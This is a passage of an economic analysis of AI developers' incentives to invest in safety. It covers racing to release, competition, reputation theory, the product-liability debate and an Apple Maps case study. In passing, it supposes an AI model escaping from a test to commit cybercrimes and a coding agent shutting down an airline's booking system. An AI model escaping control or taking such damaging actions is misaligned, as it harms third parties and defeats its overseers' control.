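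In general, Choi and colleagues find that as products become more likely to be unsafe, markets move from racing to this kind of waiting, and then to a point where nobody wants an early release. Gan describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model companies can keep racing forever when risk is low but not when it is high. Someone worried about catastrophes need not mind the waiting, because if the harm to society is large enough and the second period counts about as much as the first, it is best for everyone that neither company releases early.

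The model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. Moonshot could not do this with K3.1 Pro because it had published the weights. When a release is irreversible, the company learns about the danger too late to act on it. The model also leaves out spending on making the product safer.

### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy does model that spending, and explains why competing firms, such as the travel agencies mentioned earlier, spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider of the language model first decides how much safety training to give it, then bargains over a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training, then compete for customers. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from the other firms. The firm gains from the sales it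 takes, but the other firms lose them, so they don't add to joint profit.

The effect can be large. A firm's profit is more sensitive to its own accident costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. With five firms and γ = 0.5 the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accidents, each firm will want about 53% more data than would be best for the industry's profit.

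In the same example, the firms still use about 3% less safety data than would maximise Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from trade to the industry's profit. That measure does not directly count the harm that accidents do. The firms would use more than the welfare-maximising amount only if there were more of them or their products were closer substitutes. But adding firms also lowers each one's profit, which reduces how much each is willing to invest.

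The provider's safety training helps every firm at once, so a dollar spent there can do more good than a dollar spent by one travel agency. But the provider invests before it bargains with the firms, so it keeps only part of the value. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each bargain, through a flat subscription, and quadrupling its safety data only doubles the benefit to the firms. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider will collect about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't do so because each bargains separately. Tsoy reports a similar case in an extension where the provider is liable for accidents, so the result does not depend entirely on the firms taking all the blame.

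Since Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, its encouraging finding applies only to smaller errors that become less frequent with more training data. Competition improves safety only where safety affects sales or costs soon enough for a company to notice. Trout makes this distinction for AI companies. Developers lose business when their chatbots give false information, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem. Preventing a disaster that may never happen wins few customers, and it takes researchers away from work that would win more.

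The wider literature that Trout reviews is similarly divided. When the harm falls on customers, firms selling close substitutes can take too much care, and firms facing weaker competition can take too little. There is little evidence about harm to outsiders. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. Past experience therefore doesn't justify assuming that a competitive industry will be either careless or careful.

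### Safety research and the industry's reputation

Competing companies are most likely to neglect the safety measures that benefit every company in the industry. Research that rivals can copy, discussed earlier, is one example. Even without copying, competition makes research harder to fund, because the research costs the same however few users a company has. Suppose a method of detecting dangerous behaviour costs $10 million to develop and saves a company $1 per user. A single company with 20 million users would develop it. If five companies had 4 million users each, none of them would, although together they would save $20 million. If they could also copy each other, each would have a further reason to wait for another to pay.

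How much this matters depends on how much exploratory research remains. In 2025, Trout pointed out that the fields of testing for dangerous capabilities and controlling AI systems that nobody can fully trust were about a year old, which suggests that much remained to be done.

Copying can also do some good. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its discoveries about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In reality companies publish late and keep some discoveries to themselves. Gan's result is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model teams learn only how far ahead or behind they are, and judge from that how much safety to give up, whereas published discoveries would let those behind catch up.

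An industry's reputation is another shared good. After a disaster, customers and voters may lose trust in AI in general, including AI from companies that had nothing to do with it. Suppose a disaster would cost an industry of five equal companies 1,000 in lost business, spread evenly. The company responsible would lose only 200. By the formula in the earlier example, if it faced no other costs, it would spend about 4 on precautions, but the industry would want it to spend about 22.

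Trout compares this with nuclear power. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. In the United States, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole industry, and plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", in the words of a book that Trout cites. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on their safety. Plant owners must belong to the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which takes account of the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

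The example supports the reputation reply up to a point, since fear for a shared reputation did lead companies to police each other. But they did so only after a serious accident, and they were backed by a regulator that could revoke licences. The institute once forced out a plant owner's senior executives by passing damaging information to that regulator. The same fear can also encourage secrecy. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, but when the case began to reveal poor practices on both sides, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and it ended abruptly out of court.

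AI developers may find it harder to copy the institute. American electric utilities in 1979 were mostly regulated local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. AI developers sell to the same customers, and some may hope to gain from a rival's scandal.

### Signs to look for

An analyst can seldom measure the quantities in these models but can look for signs of them. The findings may differ between kinds of harm, even for the same product.

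1. How much does a company gain by being first? The best evidence is what happens to a leader's customers once a rival has caught up. If most of them stay, early release is tempting. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why they might, or why a leader might pull further ahead: data from users improves the product, a company can use its best model to build the next one, and the cost of training leaves room for few competitors. They also note work suggesting that user data matters less when rivals can obtain similar data or when the improvement soon levels off. A lead that ends with the next rival release, as Moonshot's might, is a weaker reason to cut testing.

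2. How easily can customers switch? Long contracts are one obstacle, and an AI agent that has learned its user's habits is another. Easy switching reduces the first-mover advantage and lets customers leave after an accident, and both effects encourage care. It does not help with dangers that customers cannot see or do not mind. There it mostly lets them leave a cautious company for a faster one.

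3. Who gets the blame? Contracts, lawsuits and news reports about past incidents show whether people hold responsible the company that trained the model, the business that used it, or AI in general. If they blame the business that used it, the company that trained the model probably invests too little. If they blame AI in general, every company does.

4. How similar are the models? Similar products and similar faults have opposite effects. When buyers regard two products as interchangeable but can tell which is safer, the companies have to compete on safety. When the models have the same hidden faults, because they share training data, methods or an underlying model, a premature release is more likely. One practical test is whether an attack that makes one company's model misbehave also works on its rivals' models.

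## How to estimate what a damaged reputation would cost

The developer in the worked example stood to lose 400 in damages and nothing from a damaged reputation. To include reputation in the estimate, an analyst has to work out how much profit the company would lose if its customers stopped trusting it. A theory that economists developed in the early 1980s explains where this profit comes from and why a company in a highly competitive market may have little of it to lose.

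### Why trusted sellers charge more

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but afterwards they tell one another what they got, and they all stop buying from a seller that cheats. Losing customers does not deter cheating if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making a good product. The seller then earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by cheating them once. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality.

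A seller keeps its quality up as long as the extra income it expects in future is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating, so honesty requires a price above cost. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" and find the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

The premium attracts new sellers, but they can't win business by undercutting, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. They compete by spending on things that would be worthless without their customers' trust, such as a logo or an expensive sign. This spending uses up the excess profit and serves as collateral, since a seller that cheats loses what it spent. Assets that keep their value elsewhere are poor collateral. After a scandal, an AI developer could still rent its data centre to a rival,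 but a model that nobody wanted to use would be worth little.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, argues that the premium also repays the seller for building its reputation. A new seller has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn the difference.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a company can save S by cutting quality. Its customers' trust is worth m a year in profit, and there is a chance d that they will find out, blame the company and leave for good. The company would then lose m every year from the next year on. At a discount rate of r, the yearly percentage by which it values later money less, that loss is worth m/r today. The company stays honest if

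S ≤ d·m/r.

If a company earns a yearly profit of 120, the discount rate is 10% and cheating is certain to be discovered, the company has 1,200 to lose, so it will not cheat to save less than that. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, any saving above 600 would make cheating profitable. The same condition applies if the company could save S every year until someone noticed, with d as the yearly chance of discovery.

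In a working-paper version of his article *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), Shapiro points out that long delays before buyers discover poor quality, infrequent purchases and customers who are slow to change their minds all have the same effect as a higher discount rate. He mentions that buyers may find safety features hard to judge even after purchase. His *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) gives a more general reason to doubt that reputation is enough to ensure quality. Reputation rewards quality only after a delay, so it can work only imperfectly, and sellers who choose their quality once and for all will choose lower quality than they would if buyers were well informed.

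A minimum standard can make it easier for reputation to keep a company honest, because it limits how much the company can save by cheating. If the law rules out the worst shortcuts, so that cheating saves 200 instead of 500, the yearly profit needed to keep the company honest falls from 50 to 20, assuming that cheating is certain to be discovered and the discount rate is 10%. But as Shapiro notes, the standard also hurts some buyers, who would have preferred the cheaper product it removes.

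The condition is easy to misapply to accidents. Nearly everyone who buys a bad washing machine finds out, but most unsafe AI releases would cause no catastrophe, so the relevant comparison is between the saving and the expected loss of reputation, not the reputation's full value. Suppose the developer in the example spends 30 on precautions instead of the ideal 90. This saves 60 and raises the risk of an accident from 1% to 2.5%. With a reputation worth 1,200, the expected loss of reputation rises by 1.5% of 1,200, or 18. Including the 400 in damages, the expected loss rises by 24, which is still less than the saving, so the company makes the cut.

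### Adding reputation to the example

It is simpler to treat the reputational penalty as part of the company's loss if an accident happens. The formula for p(x) already covers the chance of the accident, so d now means the chance that customers blame the company once one has occurred. The company's loss is

L = damages + d·m/r.

If customers are certain to blame the company, L rises from 400 to 1,600. By the earlier formula, the company now spends 30 on precautions instead of 10, and the risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. The total cost to everyone falls from 510 to 280, while the lowest possible total is 190. The threat to its reputation therefore removes 230 of the 320 in avoidable cost, though the company still spends only a third of the ideal amount.

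The 280 leaves out the company's lost profit, on the assumption that rivals with equally good products take over its sales. If customers instead stopped buying such products altogether, the lost profit would add an expected 30.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Reputational penalty | Company spends | Remaining risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational penalty | 0 | 10 | 5% | 510 |
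| Profit of 120 a year, discounted at 10% | 1,200 | 30 | 2.5% | 280 |
| Discount rate of 40% | 300 | 16.5 | 3.8% | 394 |
| 50% chance of blame | 600 | 21.6 | 3.2% | 338 |
| Customers return after three years | 298 | 16.4 | 3.8% | 395 |
| Customers do not care about the victims | 0 | 10 | 5% | 510 |
| Profit at stake grows by 5% a year | 2,400 | 42.9 | 1.9% | 232 |

A discount rate of 40% might suit a start-up that could fail within a few years, or managers who expect to leave soon. If customers come back after three years, the penalty falls by about as much as it does at that rate, so an estimate that assumes permanent damage may be four times too high. Growth raises the penalty. Klein and Leffler find that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because more of its income lies in the future. This strengthens the reputation reply for AI companies that expect to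 grow quickly, since even those that make no profit today may have a great deal of future income to lose.

The reputational penalty would have to be 9,600, or 960 a year, to bring spending up to the ideal 90. The theory gives no reason to expect a penalty of that size, because the penalty depends on what customers are worth to the company, while the best level of spending depends on the harm. A company can also spend too much. If the accident did only 1,000 of harm, a company that stood to lose 1,600 would spend 30, when the best amount is about 21.6.

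### When customers will punish a company

The chance of blame depends on whether customers notice the harm and trace it to the right company. If a coding agent shuts down an airline's booking system, the airline's engineers can probably find the cause. But if a criminal uses an AI model to steal hospital records, the patients may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify the seller responsible, the whole industry loses sales.

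The profit at stake depends on whether customers care and can switch to another seller. Even angry customers stay if they have no alternative. But if a dozen companies sell similar products, the price may be so close to cost that losing a customer hardly affects profit. Reputation therefore works best as an incentive when customers have some choice but sellers still earn a premium.

*On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) distinguishes two motives customers may have for avoiding a firm that harmed someone else. They may want to punish it, though each would rather leave that burden to others, or they may have learned something about how it is likely to treat them. Iacobucci thinks the second, self-interested motive is more plausible in large commercial markets. If so, harm to strangers matters most when it makes customers fear for themselves. A model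 that escaped from a test and committed cybercrimes would worry any business that ran it on its own computers, whoever the victims were. Grok's pictures of strangers gave most users much less reason to worry about their own safety.

What customers learn from an accident also depends on how other companies behave. If a test would have prevented the accident, a developer that skipped it looks careless when every careful developer runs it, but the accident reveals little about any one developer when nobody does. Iacobucci shows that a fine can therefore change the reputational penalty. A company that breaks a rule despite a heavy fine looks especially reckless, which makes the reputational penalty larger. But a heavy fine also makes some careless companies comply, so compliance becomes weaker evidence of good character and the reputational penalty may shrink. An analyst therefore can't assume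 that customers would react to an accident the same way after the law changes.

Finally, the harm has to come while the company still has something to lose. Klein and Leffler give an extreme case, in which everyone knows when a seller will close. The seller has no reason to be honest in its last year, so buyers will not pay a premium then. That leaves it nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. The argument fails if the closing date is uncertain, as it usually is, but it is still a reason to worry about a company close to bankruptcy.

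### Can reputation replace liability?

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) is the best-known legal argument for relying on reputation. It considers whether letting injured customers sue manufacturers is worth the cost. Lawsuits can make products safer, but Polinsky and Shavell count only the safety that lawsuits add to what market forces and regulation already achieve. Lawsuits also compensate victims, but insurance already covers many of their losses. Lawsuits raise the prices of risky products, which warns buyers, but legal costs may push those prices too high. For each dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

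Polinsky and Shavell think market forces work best for widely sold products. Journalists and regulators are eager to expose a fault that could affect tens of thousands of people, while a fault in a local manufacturer's space heaters would attract much less attention. A large company also has more sales to lose. Tylenol's market share, for example, fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. They add that researchers had found no measurable gain in safety from liability for three widely sold products (small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine). They conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market forces and regulation are strong.

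This argument seems to fit a popular chatbot that gives its users bad advice well. But Polinsky and Shavell say that customers react less when harm is small, rare, hard to trace, long delayed or concealed. Many of the AI harms that worry people most fit at least one of these descriptions.

They also exclude harm to strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. They cite Exxon, whose revenue rose in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. This is weak evidence, because an oil company's revenue also depends on the price of oil. They may go too far in saying that market forces do nothing for strangers, because some customers will draw conclusions about their own safety from harm to others. But they are right that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

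Their argument also does not support having neither liability nor regulation. They rely on both regulation and reputation to keep products safe, so anyone who cites them against an AI safety rule would have to show that reputation is enough without one.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence for market discipline is a collection of anecdotes. Customers take time to recognise a danger, and people suffer in the meantime. Faulty Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Customers then punished the company, halving its worldwide sales according to a study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, but this was too late for the victims.

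Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that reputation depends partly on the lawsuits it is supposed to replace. Reporters may need a court case to uncover what a manufacturer knew, and the case is itself news. If people could no longer sue, the reputational penalty might shrink too. They attribute the lack of evidence on safety to a small number of crude studies, two of them on unusual products. An aircraft maker, for example, has to prevent crashes to sell aircraft at all. In a 1983 study they cite, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms and found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or concern for reputation did, although it often gave designers no clear direction.

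Polinsky and Shavell replied to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), denying that they had proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They noted that the critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accident rates and had ignored the legal costs, which Polinsky and Shavell compared to a $100 fee for every $100 withdrawn from a cash machine. They accepted that lawsuits can reveal dangers, but doubted that this matters much for popular products, because their faults usually become known anyway.

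For AI, which side has the better argument depends on the kind of harm. When a fault is frequent and its victims are the users, it will probably become known without a lawsuit, so Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about the value of liability are reasonable. When the evidence is in a developer's internal test results, Goldberg and Zipursky have the better argument. Their point about delay is even more serious when the harm is irreversible.

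### Rewards for concealment and for looking safe

Customers act on what they believe, so a company can protect its reputation by hiding a danger as well as by removing it. Suppose the developer in the example could pay 5 to keep its safety records so secret that its chance of being blamed for an accident fell from 100% to 50%. The combined cost of its precautions and expected losses would fall from 70 to about 53, so the secrecy would be well worth its price. With less to fear from an accident, the company would also cut its safety spending from 30 to 21.6. The total cost to everyone, including the cost of the secrecy, would rise from 280 to about 343.

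The more valuable a company's reputation is, the more the company gains by hiding a danger. Tobacco companies insisted for years that nobody had proved their products harmful. The main deterrent is the chance that the concealment will be exposed and make the scandal worse. Exposure is more likely where courts, journalists or regulators can obtain internal documents.

Customers may also punish a company that did nothing wrong. Audi's yearly sales in the United States fell from 74,000 cars to about 23,000 in the late 1980s, after reports that the cars accelerated without warning. A government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. As Polinsky and Shavell argue, the case shows how strongly beliefs about safety affect sales. But a company has no reason to spend money on precautions against a loss that they would not prevent. If false alarms account for half the reputational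 penalty that an AI company fears, only the other half gives it a reason to make its models safer.

Customers' beliefs about safety can also be too favourable. In one survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite, 43% of people thought bottled water was safer than tap water, and only 3% thought the reverse. A year's supply of bottled water cost more than $400, compared with 51 cents for tap water. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that buyers may exaggerate the difference in safety. An AI company could similarly profit from tests that impress customers but do little to reduce the danger.

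Klein and Leffler argue that ornate shopfronts and heavy advertising can be useful when customers do not know a company's costs, because they show that the company has invested a lot in its name and would lose that investment by cheating. This reassurance is worth something only if customers would eventually discover the cheating, and they may not if the danger is a rare catastrophe.

Better public information would reduce the rewards for both concealment and display. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that governments could cheaply run public websites that track product problems, increasing the penalty for selling dangerous products. Companies with good reputations may not welcome this. In Shapiro's model, better information and higher minimum standards both lower the premium buyers must pay to keep a seller honest, and so reduce the value of established companies' existing reputations.

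## Apple Maps as a test of lasting brand damage

Apple Maps is the usual example of customers staying away for years after a failure, and enough evidence survives to check whether they did.

### The launch and the repairs

For years Google supplied the maps on the iPhone. Jesdanun (2015) recounts in *Apple Maps, once a laughingstock, now dominates iPhones* that by 2012 many drivers wanted spoken turn-by-turn directions, which Google offered only on phones running its own Android system. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, cites press reports that Google was reluctant to supply the feature without more control over the app, which Apple would not give. Apple also had reason to stop sending a competitor data about where iPhone users went.

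On September 19, 2012, Apple released a new version of the iPhone's operating system that replaced Google's maps app with Apple's own. The errors were obvious and often funny. The Statue of Liberty was missing from New York harbour, and the app placed some train stations under water and labelled Madison Square Garden, an indoor arena, as a park because of the word "Garden". It also left out many towns and businesses, had no public-transport directions, and sent one driver towards a road that no longer existed.

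Nine days later Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised in an open letter. According to Datamation, he suggested that while Apple improved Maps, customers could download Bing, MapQuest or Waze, or use Google's and Nokia's maps on the web. Elmer-DeWitt (2012) remarked in *Tim Cook apologizes for Apple’s new Maps app* that this was unusual advice from any chief executive. Within about two months of the apology, Apple announced the departure of Scott Forstall, who was in charge of the iPhone's software, and reportedly fired the manager of the Maps team.

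The repairs took much longer. Apple corrected errors that users reported, bought several mapping companies and increased the Maps staff from "dozens" to "several thousand", according to BGR. Around 2014 it began to replace data licensed from other companies, according to MacStories' *Apple is Rebooting Its Maps App with Rebuilt Map Data*. The new maps used images from satellites and Apple's own vehicles, and anonymised fragments of iPhone users' journeys. MacRumors (2018) reported that they would appear first around San Francisco and reach the rest of the United States over the following year. By 2026 heise online's *Tim Cook* rated the app as good as Google Maps, and better in some respects.

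In April 2026 Cook, who was preparing to step down, told a staff meeting that the launch had been his "first really big mistake" as chief executive. He said the product wasn't ready and Apple had missed this because its testing was too local, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tim Cook Regrets Maps Flub, Sees Apple Watch as Proudest Work* (2026). Eddy Cue, who took over Maps in 2012, had given much the same explanation ten years earlier, saying that the maps of Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters, were good, so the people who worked there saw little wrong.

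### Who and what suffered

Apple Maps' reputation certainly suffered, but most of the evidence is anecdotal. In 2015 Jesdanun found an iPhone owner in Texas who still copied addresses into Google by hand because Apple had once given her bad directions. Another owner, in Maryland, had heard so many horror stories that he almost didn't try the app, but by 2015 he used it without hesitation. In 2018 TechRadar ran the headline *Apple Maps is still terrible, but Apple is doing something about it*.

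The headline may have been fair. Fortune (2018) noted that reviewers still generally rated Google Maps higher for accuracy and ease of use. Lasting brand damage means people think worse of a product than it now deserves. One could test for this by asking people to compare two sets of directions without telling them which company supplied each. There is no good survey of this kind for Apple Maps, nor one that tracked opinion of the app from year to year.

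The data on usage are better. Computerworld's *Once-pilloried Apple Maps gets the last laugh* (2013) cites estimates by the research firm comScore that 58.3% of American iPhone owners opened Apple Maps at least once in September 2013, a year after its launch. At most 42% avoided it completely that month, and some of them presumably didn't need a map. Apple Maps had reached 63.7% of iPhone owners in July, but Google Maps also lost users between July and September, so there is no sign that people were going back to Google.

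comScore did not publish a separate figure for Google Maps on iPhones. The best one comes from *United States v. Google*, the case in which the Justice Department accused Google of illegally maintaining its search monopoly by paying to be the default, the option already selected on a new device. Michael Roszak, a Google finance executive, had written in a 2020 email that almost two years after the switch, use of Google Maps on iPhones was at about 40% of its earlier peak, according to Nylen, in *Google lost map traffic with Apple Maps switch on iPhones, executive says*. The public version of the email omits the chart, so outsiders cannot see how quickly use fell or whether it was recovering.

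At first, iPhone owners could reach Google's maps only through a web browser. When Google released an iPhone app in December 2012, users downloaded it more than 10 million times in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2013). This suggests that many people were unhappy with Apple's maps or at least wanted an alternative. But the Google app had been available for well over a year by the time of Roszak's figure, so the lack of an alternative cannot explain why use of Google's maps was still so low.

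In June 2015 Apple announced that it received 5 billion map requests a week and that people used its maps 3.5 times as often as the next most popular maps app on its devices. Elmer-DeWitt (2015) pointed out in *Why 3.5 times more Apple users choose Apple Maps over Google Maps* that these were almost the only usage figures either company had published. Later that year comScore gave Apple only a modest lead on American iPhones, but it counted monthly users rather than how often they used each service. Apple's figure may also include people who never chose the app, since tapping an address in an email opened Apple Maps automatically.

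European usage data adds little evidence about whether the damage to Apple Maps' reputation lasted. In November 2025 Apple notified the European Commission that Maps met the thresholds of the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms (European Commission, *Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The Commission decided not to apply the law to the app, partly because of its "relatively low overall usage rate in the EU" (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). That rate depends on how many Europeans own iPhones as well as on how many iPhone owners like the app.

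None of these figures measures the damage, which is the difference between how many people used Apple Maps and how many would have used it if it had worked from the start.

Apple's phone sales show no sign of harm. The iPhone 5, which came with the new maps, sold more than five million units in its first three days, about a million more than the previous model. In September 2012 the research firm ChangeWave surveyed 4,270 people, mostly in North America. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *ChangeWave*, reports that 0% of those unlikely to buy the new phone gave the reported problems with Maps as a reason, while 61% said their current phone was good enough. The survey was taken within days of the launch, too early to detect a slow loss of trust, and ChangeWave's panel consisted largely of early adopters.

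There is no good estimate of how much the release of Apple Maps affected Apple's share price. The usual method is an event study, which estimates the cost of a piece of news from the share-price movement that the wider market does not explain. This would be hard to do here because the iPhone 5 went on sale two days after the maps came out, and investors were reacting to both.

One reason to expect little effect on sales is that Apple made its money from phones rather than maps. Eric Clemons, a Wharton professor, told *Knowledge at Wharton* that nobody would abandon an iPhone for an Android phone over the maps alone. Apple also had no advertising income from the app to lose, since it planned to introduce advertisements there only in 2026. When a customer switched to Google Maps, Apple lost some data and future opportunities but hardly any current profit. That probably made it easier for Cook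 to recommend rival map apps.

The managers responsible suffered more clearly than the company did. Apple (2012) presented Forstall's departure as part of a reorganisation to encourage collaboration, while VentureBeat later attributed it to his refusal to apologise publicly for the maps. *A second head rolls in the wake of Apple's map debacle* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012) reports that Cue fired Richard Williamson, who oversaw the Maps team, citing unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek. Fear for their own careers can make managers careful even when the company has little to lose. But this works only if their superiors notice the failure and care about it, and Cook himself kept his job for another 14 years.

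### The iPhone 4 antenna

The iPhone 4, released two years before Apple Maps, had a fault that bothered more owners than Maps later did. Its antenna ran around the outside of the case, and gripping the phone could weaken the signal. Apple issued a software update and gave away plastic bumpers that covered the antenna. Steve Jobs, then chief executive, pointed out that rival phones had similar problems.

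In ChangeWave's surveys, 64% of new iPhone 4 owners said they had experienced no problem with the antenna, while 90% of people using the new operating system said the same about Maps. Only 3% called Maps a very big problem, compared with 7% for the antenna, according to MacDailyNews (2012). Despite the antenna problem, 72% of iPhone 4 owners were very satisfied with the phone. The Christian Science Monitor's *iPhone 4* reported that this was lower than the previous model's 82% but higher than the figure for almost every other smartphone.

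In autumn 2012 Peter Fader, a marketing professor at Wharton, described the antenna affair as "entirely forgotten" and predicted that people would forget about Maps too. He was wrong about Maps, which journalists were still mocking in 2018. The difference may be that Apple soon replaced the iPhone 4 with a new model, while the Maps app kept its name and stayed on the same phones as a better-known rival. Two cases are too few to confirm this. Apple's phone business stayed healthy through both affairs, so how long people remember a failure is a poor guide to how much it harmed the company.

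### How the default protected Apple

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) uses Apple Maps as evidence that a default can win users for a bad product. It cites testimony from the department's expert witness, Antonio Rangel, that defaults influence users even when the default product is inferior. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Apple Maps "exhibit number one" for the power of defaults.

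Both witnesses were on the same side of the dispute, and Microsoft wanted its own search engine to become the iPhone's default. But according to the document, use of Google Maps rose on Android while it collapsed on iPhones, so a general loss of interest in Google's maps cannot explain the collapse. Google itself used the episode when estimating what would happen if it lost the search default on Apple's browser.

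The judge, who ruled against Google, credited Rangel's testimony about search habits. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) explains that many people do not know which search engine they are using or that they can change it, and that even small obstacles deter those who try. In a Google study of 26 users, 12 did not notice that their iPhones had switched from Google to Microsoft's Bing. Defaults are more powerful on phones than on desktop computers, but they are weaker when the product is poor or when users have come to prefer a rival over many years. Apple Maps had both disadvantages in 2012, but most iPhone owners were using it within a year.

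A default can also matter when the product has not changed. In 2017 Russian regulators made Google offer Android users a choice of search engines. By 2019 Google had lost about 19% of search share, according to the Justice Department, and the Russian company Yandex had overtaken it. Google's share held steady on Russian iPhones and desktop computers, where it remained the default.

Many people may have used Apple Maps because it had improved. Jesdanun credits the repairs as well as the default, and reports that many users had returned while many newer iPhone owners had never seen the app at its worst. But the high figures for 2013 came before Apple began to rebuild its data, when it had made only smaller corrections. The default was probably the main reason for those figures, and it gave Apple time to make the repairs. The damage to the app's name, and to its reputation with some users, therefore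 lasted for years, but there is little evidence of similar damage to Apple's business.

Being the default product can greatly reduce what a company spends on safety. In the worked example, the developer spent 30 on precautions when an accident would have cost it 400 in damages and 1,200 from losing every customer. If its product were the default and only 40% of customers left, the reputational penalty would fall to 480. The developer would then spend about 20 on precautions, and the total cost to everyone would rise from 280 to about 357.

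### Which AI failures resemble Apple Maps

Apple's mistake was unusually easy to punish and correct. Anyone could see the errors immediately, the people who got lost were mostly Apple's customers, everyone knew who had made the app, and Apple could keep correcting the maps after release. Few of the AI failures discussed so far have all four features.

| AI failure | Visible soon? | Harms mostly users? | Traceable to the developer? | Repairable? |
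|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives its user false information | Often | Yes | Yes | Mostly, in a later version |
| A coding agent shuts down an airline's booking system | Yes | The airline is a user, but its passengers are not | Usually | The software is, but missed flights are not |
| Grok produces sexualised pictures of real people | Yes | No | Yes | The company can block new pictures but cannot recall copies |
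| A criminal uses an open-weight model to steal hospital records | Perhaps not | No | Rarely | No |

The chatbot is the closest match to Apple Maps, though its errors may be harder to notice. A driver who arrives at the wrong place knows that the map was wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that the answer was false. The Grok pictures were as visible and as easy to trace as Apple's errors, but they often showed third parties.

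The Apple Maps comparison barely applies to the stolen hospital records. Apple had to pay thousands of people to work on its maps, but Moonshot avoids the cost of repairs because it cannot recall its published weights. A company that expects to pay for repairs has another reason to be careful, but that reason disappears when the damage is irreversible.

Some dangers are visible only to the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable when harm occurs. A 2026 opinion piece in Persuasion complains that Anthropic alone decided what to do about Mythos, a model that could help people attack critical infrastructure. The company withheld it from public release and arranged for selected partners to fix the flaws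 it had found. On this account Anthropic behaved cautiously, so the case does not show that secrecy leads to recklessness. But if the company had ignored the danger, its customers would have had no warning as obvious as the Statue of Liberty missing from Apple Maps.

Being the default may protect an unsafe AI model even more than it protected Apple Maps. People think about changing a default when it disappoints them, and Apple Maps disappointed many people. But an assistant that comes with a phone or an office program could be pleasant and accurate yet easy for criminals to misuse, and its users would then have little reason to leave.

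The launch is also a problem for the reputation reply because Apple had one of the most valuable brands in the world and still released a faulty product. Fear of damaging the brand did not prevent the release because the people in charge thought the product was ready. Reputation helped more afterwards, when Apple repaired the maps and began to let the public test unfinished versions of its operating systems. Cue said the public testing was "because of Maps", according to Fortune (2016). Learning from public use is reasonable when errors cause wrong turns, but not when they could cause catastrophes or harm people who never agreed to take part in a test.

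Apple Maps is also unrepresentative of product failures, because people cite it for being memorable. They rarely cite a small company that a bad launch destroyed, or a product whose faults nobody discovered. Apple could afford years of repairs and controlled the phone on which its app was the default. A start-up with a single product might not have survived an equally bad launch. Estimating the usual penalty requires a large number of failures, chosen regardless of how famous they became.

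## Reputational losses measured in other industries

Economists have used large samples of frauds, recalls, pollution cases and data breaches to estimate how much a damaged reputation usually costs a company, mostly by studying share prices. They have found large reputational losses for companies that harm their own customers or investors but, on average, almost none for companies that harm people they do no business with.

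### How an event study works

An event study assumes that a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. If a scandal leads them to expect less, the price falls, and the size of the fall is their estimate of the damage. The method varies little across the four decades of environmental research that Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), in *Shareholders and the environment*, review. It usually goes like this:

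1. Find the day when the news first became public. A researcher who starts from the verdict instead of the first press report will miss most of the reaction.
2. Use earlier daily prices to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market. In a simple version, their expected return is α + βM, where M is the market's return, β is how strongly the shares respond to it, and α is their usual drift.
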